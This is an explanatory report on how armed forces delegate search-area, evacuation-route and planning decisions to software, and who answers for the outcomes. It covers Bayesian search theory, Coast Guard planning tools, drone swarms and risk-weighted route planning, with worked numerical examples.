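# Military autonomy in search and rescue and battlefield planning: what machines decide and who answers for it

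## What is handed to the machine, and who normally answers for it

Armed forces have begun to give computers a part in decisions that officers and crews used to make alone: where to search for a missing pilot, which road an evacuation vehicle takes, which of several wounded people it collects first, and which plan a commander sees. Some of this software only gives advice, while some steers vehicles without anyone approving each move. Delegation here means giving a machine a decision that a person would otherwise make, whether the machine proposes an answer or acts on it directly. The related and better-known debate about autonomous weapons concerns machines that select and attack targets. A badly chosen search area or road can also kill people, although such choices look more routine.

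A 1999 rescue carried out without such machines shows which tasks could be delegated to them. Shortly after midnight on 2 May, a Serbian missile hit an American F-16 with the callsign HAMMER 34, and its pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Dave Goldfein, ejected over Serbia. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Recovery of Personnel in a Hostile Environment* (2025) reconstructs the rescue almost minute by minute. Three helicopter crews were alerted at 0016. They gathered the pilot's coordinates, the known threats and the details they would need to confirm his identity, then received authority to launch at 0102 and to carry out the mission at 0106. Just before take-off, the airborne mission commander, who was coordinating the effort from another aircraft, sent them new coordinates, which delayed them by about twelve minutes. The crews chose the route they thought would best avoid the known threats, but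 Serbian forces still fired at least three surface-to-air missiles at them. At the new coordinates they could not reach Goldfein by radio, and they held there for several minutes until the mission commander sent another position, very close to the original one. One helicopter landed near him, loaded him and was airborne again at 0245, about twenty seconds after touching down.

Somebody had to decide where to look and which route to fly, and the first location the crews acted on was wrong. The larger decision was to fly that night with the helicopters on hand. A commander can instead wait, gather more information and assemble a bigger force. NATO calls this slower option a "deliberate response" and treats it as the alternative when threat, weather or politics rule out going at once.

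Only one man was on the ground in that case, so nobody had to decide whom to take first. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone rescues three wounded soldiers stranded for month* describes a case where that choice could arise. One of the three had shrapnel wounds to the head, and another had a limb injury made worse by frostbite. The rescuers repeatedly rerouted as the situation changed and lost their first ground drone (a small uncrewed land vehicle) to two anti-tank mines. A second one, with a trailer, brought all three men out. The vehicle's rated load is 250 kilograms, roughly the weight of three men and nothing else, so anyone planning such a trip without a trailer would have to decide whom to take first.

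### The working terms

Reconnaissance means gathering information about terrain and the enemy by going to look, in person or with a sensor. It comes before most of the decisions above and often interrupts them. ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private “Spartak”* (2026) describes an evacuation in which dense mining forced a Ukrainian unit to do additional reconnaissance and move its ground robot carefully. The mission took five and a quarter hours.

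NATO defines personnel recovery as the military, diplomatic and civil efforts to recover and reintegrate isolated personnel, who are people cut off from their unit who may have to survive, hide or resist exploitation until help comes. Planners and machines are involved in the military part, which is to locate these people, support them and bring them back. Combat search and rescue, in the plain sense, is personnel recovery under threat. NATO limits the term to the rescue of people with survival and evasion training by forces that a nation has specifically organised and equipped for the job. The United Kingdom has no ambition to build such a force and relies on ordinary units. The US Air Force usage in the National Academies' *Combat Search and Rescue in Highly Contested Environments* (2018) is closer to the plain sense, with personnel recovery for any environment and combat search and rescue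 for hostile ones.

Casualty evacuation means moving wounded people by whatever vehicle is available. Winners' *MEDEVAC vs. CASEVAC* quotes US Army manuals that contrast it with medical evacuation, where medical personnel give care on the way in a dedicated, marked medical vehicle. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* adds that casualty evacuation typically uses the vehicles a unit already has for getting in, getting out or resupply. An evacuation robot fits neither description well. It may be built only to carry the wounded, but no medic rides in it. In the Spartak case, the unit could only talk to the man through an audio system in the capsule. Casualty evacuation is the better label because no one gives care on board.

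NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines a course of action as an option that would accomplish or contribute to a mission, and from which staff develop a detailed plan. The option has to state who does what, when, where and why, and, to a limited extent, how.

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers options or recommendations to a person who decides. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), emphasises that these tools do not "make" decisions but often influence them significantly. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) mentions uses ranging from advice on military strategy to the transport of weapons.

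### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

News reports use "robot" and "drone" for almost any vehicle without a crew, often without showing who makes the decisions. In 2025 a Ukrainian ground vehicle travelled 64 kilometres to bring back a soldier who had lain wounded in occupied territory for 33 days. The crew received state medals for the operation, according to the President of Ukraine's *President Awarded State Honors to the Servicemen* (2025). *Soldier*, the British Army's magazine, ran the story as *Robot rescue*. But Polskie Radio's *Ukrainian robot evacuates wounded soldier from Russian-held area after 33 days* (2025) reports, citing the Ukrainian General Staff, that the vehicle was remote-controlled, and a photograph in Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued* shows the control station from which operators guided it. The rescue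 is poor evidence about delegation because it was remote operation, in which a person steers from a distance and the machine makes few or no decisions.

An automated machine follows a rule that someone set in advance, without weighing alternatives. For example, an automated drone might fly a list of waypoints, or turn for home when its battery falls below a set level. An autonomous machine chooses among actions, such as routes or search areas, without a person making each choice. If a bridge is blocked, an autonomous vehicle works out another way across, while an automated one stops or follows its rule for blocked bridges.

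The boundary between automation and autonomy is blurred, since enough fixed rules together begin to look like choosing, and one vehicle can combine manual control, automation and autonomy. An operator may steer it by hand for most of a journey while software holds the speed and, if the radio link drops, finds the way back. The distinction still matters when something goes wrong. An investigator can question the operator about a turn the operator made, or ask the author of a fixed rule why the rule was there. When the software chose the turn on the spot, no person directly decided on it, so the people who chose the software, the data and the limits answer for it less directly.

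### Three degrees of delegation

Autonomy describes what a machine can do, which is separate from how much an armed force lets it do. Most cases fit one of three arrangements: the machine proposes and a person chooses, the machine acts unless a person stops it, or the machine acts alone within limits people set beforehand. The entries below are illustrations and do not describe particular systems.

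| Decision | Machine proposes, person chooses | Machine acts unless stopped | Machine acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | Software marks the likeliest sectors on a map; an officer assigns aircraft to one | Drones head for the top-ranked sector; an officer can recall them | Drones divide the area among themselves and redivide it as they find things |
| Route | Software displays several routes; the operator picks one | The vehicle starts down its preferred route after a short delay; the operator can halt it | The vehicle selects and changes its route with no contact |
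| Battle plan | Software drafts courses of action; the commander selects, alters or rejects them | Software sends revised tasks to units at a set time unless the commander holds them back | Software gives units new tasks as the fighting changes |

The columns differ in what happens when a person does nothing. If an officer is asleep, busy or unsure, a proposal is not carried out. In the middle column, silence counts as consent, so the officer's control depends on how long they have to object and how many other things need their attention. When the machine acts alone, the human decision was made earlier, when somebody set the boundaries of the search or listed the roads to avoid without knowing what the vehicle would encounter.

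Military writers usually describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) describes a human in the loop, who keeps control over decisions that commit a force, and a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene while the machine takes the initiative. It also describes a human "near" the loop, who shapes the framing, thresholds and intent within which the machine works. Annett wants authority to shift among these positions as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. That may suit a fast fight, but it would make accidents harder to investigate, a problem the essay does not address. An inquiry would first have to establish which arrangement was in force at the time of the accident, and whether the officer concerned knew.

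The degree of autonomy applies to each decision rather than to a whole vehicle or program. A commander may choose the plan, accept a proposed route, and let the vehicle steer around craters on its own. The labels also describe only the formal arrangement. A screen that shows one option and a countdown is formally decision support, but whether the user really chooses is an empirical question.

### The chain of command without machines

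NATO defines command as authority vested in a member of the armed forces, so under that definition software cannot hold it. The planning procedure is also written on the assumption that a person fills every post.

The commander first defines the mission, decides how much risk is tolerable, states an intent, and gives the staff criteria for judging options. The staff then draw up courses of action. Each must be possible with the time, space and resources available, and its likely gains must justify the expected casualties and other losses. It must also be complete, differ enough from the other options to be worth comparing, and accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. The staff revise or drop any option that fails before the commander sees it. If time permits, they war-game the remaining options against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves, compare them using the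 same criteria and weights, and recommend one.

The commander can accept the recommendation, modify it, merge it with another or ask the staff for a new one. NATO expects the commander to draw on their own estimate, experience and judgement as well as the staff's advice, and to explain the reasons for the choice, including the risks accepted. Subordinate commanders then receive a directive and plan and execute their own parts. They have some latitude, because the doctrine favours central intent and decentralised execution.

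Even without computers, commanders have long chosen from a list of options that their staff had already shortened. But a staff officer who removed an option can explain why, and a superior who finds the reason careless can act on it.

Personnel recovery follows the same pattern with its own posts. In NATO's scheme, the joint force commander has overall responsibility within the operations area, and a recovery centre acts on that commander's behalf. A rescue mission commander plans and executes the mission. Until that person is in position, an on-scene commander controls what happens around the survivor, then hands over. Goldfein's wingman filled this role in 1999. Speed and clear responsibility conflict here even without software. Belgium has entered a reservation against letting only the joint force command declare that a recovery event exists, arguing that holding authority so high would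 slow the rescue.

If the helicopters had lost a crew while waiting at the wrong position, an inquiry could have asked the airborne mission commander where the second set of coordinates came from and why it replaced the first. It could also have asked the crews about their route and the authorising officers what they knew at 0106. Doctrine ensures that someone is responsible for answering each of these questions, though it cannot guarantee honest answers or fair consequences.

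### Moral responsibility, legal liability and the duty to explain

That imagined inquiry would look for several things that people often confuse. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or credit, which depends largely on what they knew, what they could control and how much care they took. Legal liability concerns whether a court or other authority may punish a person or body or make them pay. It depends on the rules in force, and some rules impose it without personal fault. The duty to explain is the obligation to account for a decision to someone entitled to ask. A mission commander who passed on bad coordinates in good faith might deserve no blame and face no legal penalty, but would still owe an explanation. Accountability combines the duty to explain with bearing the consequences, and it requires an identifiable person or body to do both.

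Official positions are firm that humans remain responsible when a machine has contributed to a decision. The ICRC, in a 2025 paper on military AI, holds that the law binds the humans who use a system, not the system itself, and that they remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) records that states negotiating on autonomous weapons have agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapon systems. Both statements concern the use of force, which choosing a search sector or an evacuation route usually does not involve. SIPRI (2025) recommends that policy on decision support borrow from the weapons debate on oversight and accountability, but notes that decision support systems also raise issues which that debate has barely explored.

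Declaring that a human remains responsible does not show that a suitable human exists. Suppose a vehicle chooses its own road and carries a wounded soldier onto a mine. The operator could not see why the software selected that road. The commander had approved a system that passed its tests, and the developers had tested it carefully, but on terrain that turned out to be different. There is an accountability gap if somebody ought to answer for the death but no person or body can fairly or practically do so. Theorists disagree about whether such gaps are real or merely show that institutions have failed to assign duties in advance. The Global Challenges Foundation, which works on catastrophic risks, sees the danger starting earlier, with the erosion of the human judgement on which ethical and legal accountability rests.

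### The claimed benefits

Armed forces accept these difficulties because they expect benefits in return, most often speed. Annett assumes that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now move faster than the unaided human mind can process, but the essay gives no measurements.

A second hope is that software will let staffs consider more options. NATO acknowledges that playing out plans against an opponent can take a lot of time and staff, and in urgent cases it lets a commander have planners work on only one course of action.

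Delegation may also expose fewer people to danger. Frolova's *Ground Robot Evacuates Severely Wounded Ukrainian Soldier in First-of-Its-Kind Mission* reports that the comrades of Andrii Krul, a Ukrainian soldier badly wounded in the summer of 2025, sent a ground robot because a crewed vehicle would have put others at risk. The last claim is that an autonomous machine can keep operating when jamming or terrain cuts its communications, whereas a remotely steered one cannot.

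These benefits require different degrees of delegation. Removing the crew protects them even if a person steers the machine remotely throughout, so remote-controlled rescues support the claim about reduced exposure but are not evidence for autonomy. To provide extra options, the machine only has to propose them. To keep working without a radio link, it must be able to act alone, at least for a while, and much of the promised speed is lost if a person must approve each step. The following sections test each claim against the evidence, beginning with the choice of where to search.

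## Deciding where to search

During the Second World War, mathematicians working for the US Navy developed a method for planning searches for German submarines in the Atlantic. Bernard Koopman defined the basic quantities of search theory during this work, and Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) developed them further. Planners can use these quantities to work out where the next hour of searching is most likely to succeed, and how to revise their beliefs if they find nothing. Searchers later applied the theory to lost objects. Metron's *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft, Ships, and People* lists a submarine, an airliner and a treasure ship among them.

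### Probability maps and sweep width

Planners begin by dividing the ground or sea into areas and giving each a probability that the missing person is there. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the probability map.

The planners also need to measure how well the searcher detects objects. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) uses a "lateral range curve", which gives the chance of detecting an object at each distance from the searcher's straight track. The area under that curve is the sweep width, W. If a drone's camera detects half of the people within 500 metres on either side and nobody further away, its sweep width is 0.5 kilometres, half the width of the band it covers.

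A searcher with sweep width W, moving at speed v for time t, effectively sweeps an area of W × v × t. Dividing that by the size of the search area, A, gives the coverage, C = Wvt/A. Koopman's standard formula for the probability of detecting someone who is in the area is 1 − exp(−C). The derivation treats the track as n short pieces scattered at random over the area. Each piece has a C/n chance of catching the person, so the chance that all of them miss is (1 − C/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−C) as the pieces get shorter. A drone that flies parallel lines wastes less time on ground it has already seen, so it should do somewhat better.

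If the search finds nothing, planners update the map with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. They multiply each area's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a person there, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, a missing person may be in either of two areas of 30 square kilometres each, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A drone with a sweep width of 0.5 kilometres flies over the first area at 60 kilometres per hour for one hour. It sweeps 30 square kilometres, so coverage is 1 and it has a 63 per cent chance of detecting the person if the person is there. If it finds nothing, the first area's probability falls to about 0.26 (0.7 × 0.37) and the second's stays at 0.3. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.46 and 0.54, so the drone moves on to the second area.

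Now suppose the missing soldier was lying under camouflage that halved the true sweep width.

| | Assumed sweep width, 0.5 km | True sweep width, 0.25 km |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage after one hour | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of detecting someone in the first area | 63% | 39% |
| Map after finding nothing | 0.46 against 0.54 | 0.59 against 0.41 |
| When the two areas become equally likely | 51 minutes | 102 minutes |

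The drone should have stayed over the first area. If the camouflage works equally well in both areas, another hour there has a 23 per cent chance of finding him, compared with 16 per cent for an hour over the second. The software's arithmetic was correct, but it used too high a figure for the sensor's chance of detecting him. Planners who overrate their sensors give up on the best areas too early.

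### The Coast Guard's planning system

The US Coast Guard has used Bayesian search software since 1974. Its current system, SAROPS (Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System), entered service in 2007, and by 2010 it was the only tool the Coast Guard used to plan searches at sea.

According to Kratzke and colleagues, the user starts by entering scenarios, each a consistent story about what may have happened. One might place a boat at its last known position, while another has it continuing along its planned voyage. The user gives each scenario a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For every scenario, the software simulates 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 possible paths using wind and current data, with some random variation. It assigns a high probability to parts of the sea where many heavily weighted paths end.

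The user also enters what the searchers may be looking for. Wind pushes a life raft much more than it pushes a person in the water, so the two drift apart. A raft is also far easier to see. If an aircraft search of an area in good visibility finds nothing, a raft is much less likely to be there, but a person in the water may still be.

A second part of the program assigns aircraft and ships to rectangles, which they search in parallel lines. It starts a rectangle at the most probable cell on the map and adds or removes rows and columns as long as this raises the chance of finding the person. It places the next unit where the person would most probably be if the first unit found nothing. Then it shifts and reshapes all the rectangles until no small change helps, and tries again from a different arrangement. The resulting plan is good but not provably the best. The calculation counts only 85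 per cent of each unit's time on scene as search time, because crews also have to manoeuvre and investigate sightings.

Metron, which employs Stone and supplies the theory behind SAROPS, says the system has helped save scores of lives, including that of John Aldridge, a lobsterman who fell overboard off Long Island. A developer's account can't show how those searches would have gone with another method. The system's long service record is better evidence that trained staff can run such a system routinely.

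Search software can inherit flaws from the manual methods it automates. Frost and Stone's earlier study for the Coast Guard, *Review of Search Theory* (2001), describes how the service simplified search theory around 1957 so that officers could do the calculations by hand. After 1963 it added "field modifications" that contradicted the theory. The first computer program, introduced around 1970, largely automated the altered hand method, and several tools still had that method's flaws in 2001. By then, the Coast Guard was using more sophisticated methods to predict the path of oil spills than to search for people.

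SAROPS proposes a plan and people decide whether to use it. U.S. Coast Guard policy leaves room for "sound judgement". Engineers at the Technical University of Denmark want to delegate more to the machine. New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* describes their prototype, which should take off once someone confirms that a person has gone overboard. The drone then uses wind, current and the time since the fall to choose where to look first. Since it flies for about 30 minutes and people in cold water can die within an hour, waiting for an officer to approve each sector would remove much of the benefit.

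### Dividing the work and replanning

A group of drones or reconnaissance teams can share one probability map. Each unit takes the area where its next hour adds most to the total chance of success, given what the others are covering. A patrol on foot moves slowly, but it may see under trees that hide a person from a drone, so planners assign the patrol and the drone different sweep widths in the same wood. When one unit reports finding nothing, the best assignment for every other unit may change. If jamming blocks that report, another unit may search the same ground unnecessarily.

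Replanning after every observation makes the fullest use of what the searchers learn, but it takes computing time and battery power. If a base does the calculations, replanning also requires radio traffic that an enemy may detect. *Informative Path Planning with Limited Adaptivity* (Tan, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2023) measures how much worse a searcher does when it replans less often.

One study simulated a drone looking for a victim on grids of 8 by 8 to 10 by 10 cells, with the victim equally likely to be in any cell at the start. From high altitude, the drone could tell whether the victim was somewhere in a block of nine cells. At low altitude it could check one cell at a time, but each move between cells carried four times the travel penalty. A drone that followed one fixed plan had about twice the total penalty, on average, of one that replanned after every observation. Replanning just once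 along the way brought most of the benefit, reducing the excess to about 12 per cent according to the study's summary, or 13 per cent based on an average of the results in its table.

On a Californian road network, a drone that replanned once still travelled on average 50 per cent farther than one that replanned constantly, when the percentage excess was calculated for each case and then averaged. The average distances were almost identical, so the largest percentage excesses came in cases that constant replanning would have solved quickly. That delay matters for a wounded person who could have been found early, even if the overall average looks fine.

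The work received new attention when the *INFORMS Journal on Computing* published it. McCombs School of Business' *Charting Smarter Routes for Drones* announced that the method helps vehicles "search 15 times as fast". In the paper, the factor of 15 refers to the computing time for planning the route. On the drone grids, even constant replanning took no more than about 22 seconds of computing, so the saving would hardly shorten a real search. In the worked example above, the drone's only correction was a mistake. The researchers assumed that the sensors never err and left faulty measurements as an open question.

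Bialas, Mohebbi and colleagues compared how long three search methods took to locate a target in *From Human Teams to Autonomous Swarms* (*Drones*, January 2026). Rescue teams carried out simulated callouts outdoors, first as conventional ground missions and then with drones. The third method, a fully autonomous swarm, was tested only in a computer simulation. The researchers trained the swarm by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a reward, and its drones coordinated without a central controller.

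The simulated swarm was significantly faster and covered more ground than either of the human arrangements. But the people worked outdoors with real equipment, so some of the swarm's lead may come from autonomy and some from obstacles, weather or sensor faults that the simulation left out. A field trial of the same swarm on the same callouts could separate the two effects.

Large swarms have operated outside simulations. Oregon State University reports that a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, deployed up to 250 autonomous air and ground vehicles to gather information at urban training sites. According to IEEE Spectrum, the human supervisor's estimated workload reached overload only 3 per cent of the time, usually when the supervisor had to create several new tactics or check which vehicles were available. This suggests that one person can direct many machines without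 being overwhelmed, but it does not show that the person would notice a badly searched sector.

How the supervisor gives orders also affects what the drones find. *To Swarm or Not to Swarm* (Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of control for drone search at sea: commanding each drone, commanding the swarm as a whole, and a hybrid that allowed both. The hybrid was less work than commanding drones one by one. But users had to keep deciding which mode to use, and they detected less than users who commanded only the swarm. If an armed force adds a manual override to a search swarm, its operators may therefore have more decisions to make and detect less.

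### Missed people and false alarms

Real sweep widths depend on the terrain, the weather, the person's clothing and the software that examines the images. Trud's *Червен пиксел в снега*, a Bulgarian report based on BBC coverage, shows how much a single visual cue can matter. In September 2024 an Italian climber, Nicola Ivaldo, disappeared in the Alps. He had told no one his route, and more than 50 rescuers looked for him for nearly a week before early snow ended the search. The following July, a team chose priority zones from the terrain and his likely routes, and drones took over 2,600 photographs covering 183 hectares in five hours. Software flagged several places worth checking, and Ivaldo's body was at one of them, where the software had detected his red helmet.

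The same software also flags rocks and litter, so people have to check each result by looking more closely at the image or flying the drone back to the spot. Lowering the threshold for flagging objects finds more people, including those with less conspicuous helmets, but also produces more false alarms to check. Whoever sets the threshold changes the sweep width, even if the camera and the drone stay the same.

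Searchers also often miss people because of tree cover. Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* describes a technique that combines many images taken from different positions to partly remove the leaves and reveal the ground beneath. This would raise the sweep width over forest, but planners would need trials in that kind of forest to know by how much.

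At the U.S. Coast Guard, specialists supply these numbers well before any search. Its Research and Development Center reviewed the detection curves for people and objects on ice, which feed the sweep width tables in SAROPS. The officer running a search uses the table and normally has no time to test it. An inquiry into why a search missed someone may have to start with trials that other people ran years earlier.

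### When the missing person is hiding

Much of the data behind civilian probability maps comes from people who wanted to be found. Scientific American's *Rescue Drones Need to Learn How Lost Humans Think* reports that researchers at Virginia Tech model how lost people behave, using data from more than 140,000 incidents. A team at the University of Glasgow trained a model on past cases, with details such as the person's age, their activity and whether searchers found them near water, buildings or roads. The model simulates possible routes and produces a probability map. In virtual tests reported in MIT Technology Review's *AI-directed drones could help find lost hikers faster* (2024), the team's route planner found the missing person 19 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an existing algorithm and 8 per cent for flying in parallel stripes.

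Lost hikers often look for a road or a house, but a pilot shot down behind enemy lines has good reason to avoid both. A map learned from hikers could therefore mark the wrong places as highly likely and send drones there. The people who chose the training data made that error possible, though they may never have expected anyone to use the model in a war.

Frost and Stone divide search objects into those that do not react to the search, those that cooperate with the searcher, and those that try to evade. An isolated soldier wants to cooperate with one side and evade the other, often without knowing whose drone is overhead. Hiding from enemy cameras also reduces the sweep width of friendly ones. Training and prearranged signals can help rescuers predict where the soldier will go and when it will be safe for the soldier to come into view.

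The soldier may also move after the drone has passed. Planners can allow for this by shifting probability between areas over time, much as SAROPS does for drifting boats, but they need a plausible model of how the soldier travels. Software trained without such movement can fail badly. For a 2026 master's thesis, Leskinen trained software to control a group of uncrewed boats that had to find and engage a stationary target. It still succeeded 78 per cent of the time under jamming, but only 5 per cent when the target moved.

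Deception is harder to include in the calculation. Suppose planners in the worked example receive a distress signal from the second area before the drone takes off. If they think such a signal is four times as likely when the soldier is there as when he is in the first area, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the second area from 0.3 to 0.63, and the drone goes there. But the enemy may have captured his radio. If enemy troops could send the signal just as easily whichever area he is in, it carries no information and the map should not change. If enemy troops know where he is and want to draw the rescuers away, a signal from the second area is evidence that he is in the first.

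The factor of four is a human judgement about the enemy that the software cannot check. Confirming the person's identity helps, which is one reason the helicopter crews in the 1999 Goldfein rescue gathered authentication details before they took off. A planner that reacts automatically to each new signal lets the enemy steer the search, possibly into an ambush.

The search can also show the enemy where the missing soldier is likely to be. If drones spend an hour over one wood and ignore the next, an enemy watching them can infer which wood the searchers think more likely. Planners could hide their preference by splitting the hour equally between the two areas, but with the original figures this would lower the chance of finding the soldier from 44 to 39 per cent. Software that maximises only the chance of detection would never trade detection for concealment. A commander has to decide whether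 concealment is worth the five percentage points and instruct the software accordingly.

Some tools make such changes easy. Aerospace America describes SAFARI, software for search drones that lets users assign a "reward map" to the search area and alter it during the mission. Its developers wanted rescuers to be able to add knowledge missing from the data. In war, that could include a suspicion that a signal is false.

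### When to stop

Under the exponential formula, the chance of detection never reaches 100 per cent, so there is always some reason to continue. After the sailing ship *Bounty* sank in a storm in 2012, aircraft and ships searched about 12,000 square miles of ocean over four days, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. They never found the captain. Further searching might still have found him, but his chances of survival were falling, and the crews faced 30-foot seas and winds of 60 knots.

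Commanders therefore have to weigh the remaining chance of finding someone alive against the danger to the searchers and the other uses of their aircraft, while meeting any legal duty to search for the wounded. Search theory can estimate only the first of these, and the estimate depends on the sweep width. Suppose an armed force, as a rule, ends a search once the software calculates a 90 per cent chance that it would have found the person. In the worked example, a drone that covers both areas equally reaches that figure after about 4.6 hours. If camouflage has halved the true sweep width, the real chance is only 68 per cent when the force stops searching.

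The map may also leave out the place where the soldier is. In the example, planners assign all of the probability to the two areas, so failed searches can never raise the probability that the soldier is somewhere else. If they had set aside 10 per cent for "elsewhere" at the start, a failed search of both areas with a true 90 per cent chance of detection would raise that to 53 per cent, giving them a reason to look further afield instead of stopping.

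A fixed stopping rule moves the decision to end a search from the mission commander to whoever chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier and without any particular missing person in mind. The commander can take back that decision by treating the software's figure as one piece of advice. To judge that advice, the commander needs to know who estimated the sweep width and whether they tested it on someone who was trying to hide.

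## Choosing a route under threat

After searchers find a wounded soldier, a vehicle has to carry him out across ground where mines, drones or artillery may destroy it. Software can propose a route to an operator or steer the vehicle along one. In both cases, it assigns a penalty to crossing each part of a map, searches for the path with the lowest total penalty, and changes the path when sensors detect something new.

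### From terrain to a cost map

Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, describe a route planner that they demonstrated during a Portuguese Army exercise. The software divides the ground into squares, for example 25 metres on a side, and treats each square as a point in a graph, a network of points joined by lines. A line connects two neighbouring squares unless an obstacle lies between them. The travel time along a line is its length divided by the speed the vehicle can manage on that slope and surface.

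Threats need a separate calculation because intelligence officers seldom know exactly where the enemy is, so they assign each square a probability that a particular threat is there. A detection curve gives the threat's chance of detecting the vehicle at each distance, from certainty at close range to zero at the edge of its reach. The software multiplies the two probabilities for every possible enemy position and adds the results. If two threats have chances of 0.2 and 0.1 of detecting the vehicle in a given square, the combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. It then multiplies this by a factor for the consequences of detection, such as how lethal the threat is.

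A vehicle survives a route only if it survives every square, so the survival probabilities multiply. But search algorithms add costs, so the software converts each square's risk R into a cost of −ln(1 − R). Two squares with survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have costs of 0.105 and 0.223. The sum, 0.328, converts back to a survival probability of 0.72, which is 0.9 × 0.8.

The objective function, the formula that the software minimises, combines this risk with time. Oerlemans, Shi and Popović (2026), in *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief*, simulated a ground vehicle with drones scouting for it. The software minimises T + βE, where T is travel time, E is accumulated exposure to the enemy, and β is the number of seconds that one unit of exposure is worth. They set β at 2,000 seconds, so the software will take a detour of up to 33 minutes to avoid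 one unit of exposure, which corresponds to a 63 per cent chance of detection. A person has to choose β, because it cannot be derived from measurements of the terrain or the enemy.

### Finding the cheapest path

A* (pronounced "A star") is the usual algorithm for searching such a graph. It keeps a list of partial routes and scores each one by adding the cost so far to an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost, such as the time needed to cover the straight-line distance at top speed. It then extends the route with the lowest score. If a route along the road has taken 6 minutes and needs at least 10 more, while one through a wood has taken 4 and needs at least 14 more, A* extends the road route first. It stops when a complete route has the lowest score on the list. If the estimates never exceed the true remaining cost, no other route on that map has a lower cost. In a maze benchmark that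 Soares and Grilo cite, A* found the same path as an older algorithm without such estimates, but examined 323 points instead of 738.

Planners can adapt the same search to avoid danger more strictly. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a threat map where each pixel gives the probability of failing to cross it, and a modified A* that routes through dangerous areas only when necessary.

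Commanders may also want a firm limit on risk, such as the fastest route with no more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the vehicle. This makes the search harder because the software can no longer keep only the best route to each point, since a slow, safe start may leave room for a risky shortcut later. It has to track time and risk separately and discard a partial route only when another route to the same point is both faster and safer.

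Soares and Grilo let the commander choose among a weighted sum, a risk ceiling for each square and a time budget for the whole route. On a map of a Portuguese military training area, the fastest route was 4.45 kilometres long and took 20 minutes, with almost no chance of survival. The safest was 13.17 kilometres long and took 133 minutes, with a 36 per cent chance of survival. A ceiling of 15 per cent risk per square produced the same route as the safest option. They report that a fallback took over when a ceiling was too strict to allow a direct path, which probably happened here. A route that obeys such a ceiling can still be very dangerous, since ten squares in a row at 15 per cent would leave only a 20 per cent chance of survival. To limit the total risk, a commander therefore has to set a limit on the whole route.

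The survival percentages are useful for ranking routes, but a commander should not read them as forecasts. They match the reported risk totals only if one divides those totals by 20 before converting them back to percentages. The method also treats the risk in each square as independent. Halving the size of the squares would double the number the vehicle crosses and lower its calculated survival, unless someone rescaled the risks.

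A path on a grid also has sharp corners that a vehicle at speed cannot follow. Sampling-based planners try many random paths instead. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) used one to drive an all-terrain vehicle. Such a planner generates many sequences of steering and throttle commands, predicts where each would take the vehicle, scores the resulting paths on the cost map and favours those with the lowest scores. It handles real vehicle motion well but can miss a narrow gap if no sampled path passes through.

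The costs on that map were uncertain, since tall grass may hide a rock, so the software estimated a range of possible costs for each small patch of ground. One version of the planner used the average. Another could use the average of only the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk, which gives uncertain ground a higher cost. This version was more cautious when the vehicle was moving fast and less cautious when it was making little progress. A casualty aboard a vehicle stuck near a suspected minefield might prefer more caution, so setting the speeds that trigger the change also involves a human judgement about risk.

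When sensors find a new threat, ARGUS can repair the route by recalculating only the stretch around the threat. The commander decides beforehand how much time the repair may add to the trip. Soares and Grilo tested this by placing new threats partway along their planned routes. For the route with a 30-minute budget, the repair raised the calculated chance of survival from 1.5 to 5.3 per cent but lengthened the trip to 45 minutes. That may be acceptable for a vehicle carrying ammunition, but the formula doesn't account for how the extra 15 minutes could affect a wounded soldier.

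### A fast road and a covered road

Suppose a vehicle has just collected a casualty and can take either of two roads to a hospital. The direct road takes 20 minutes, with a 15 per cent chance of losing the vehicle. The covered road runs through woods and takes 45 minutes, with a 5 per cent chance of losing it. Losing the vehicle kills everyone aboard. The casualty's risk of dying from the wounds is about 1 per cent a minute, so the chance of surviving the wounds for t minutes is exp(−0.01t).

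The casualty survives if the vehicle gets through and the casualty does not die of the wounds first. The probability of survival is 0.85 × exp(−0.20), or 0.70, on the direct road and 0.95 × exp(−0.45), or 0.61, on the covered road. The probability of death is therefore 0.30 on the direct road and 0.39 on the covered road. Each crew member adds 0.15 expected deaths on the direct road and 0.05 on the covered road.

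| People aboard | Expected deaths, direct road | Expected deaths, covered road | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty only | 0.30 | 0.39 | Direct |
| Casualty and one crew member | 0.45 | 0.44 | Covered, narrowly |
| Casualty and two crew members | 0.60 | 0.49 | Covered |

Removing the crew therefore protects them and also changes which road is best for the casualty. An armed force that copies the risk settings of its crewed ambulances into an uncrewed vehicle may needlessly send the wounded by the slower road. For example, a 10 per cent limit on vehicle losses would rule out the direct road and raise the casualty's chance of death from 30 to 39 per cent to protect the vehicle.

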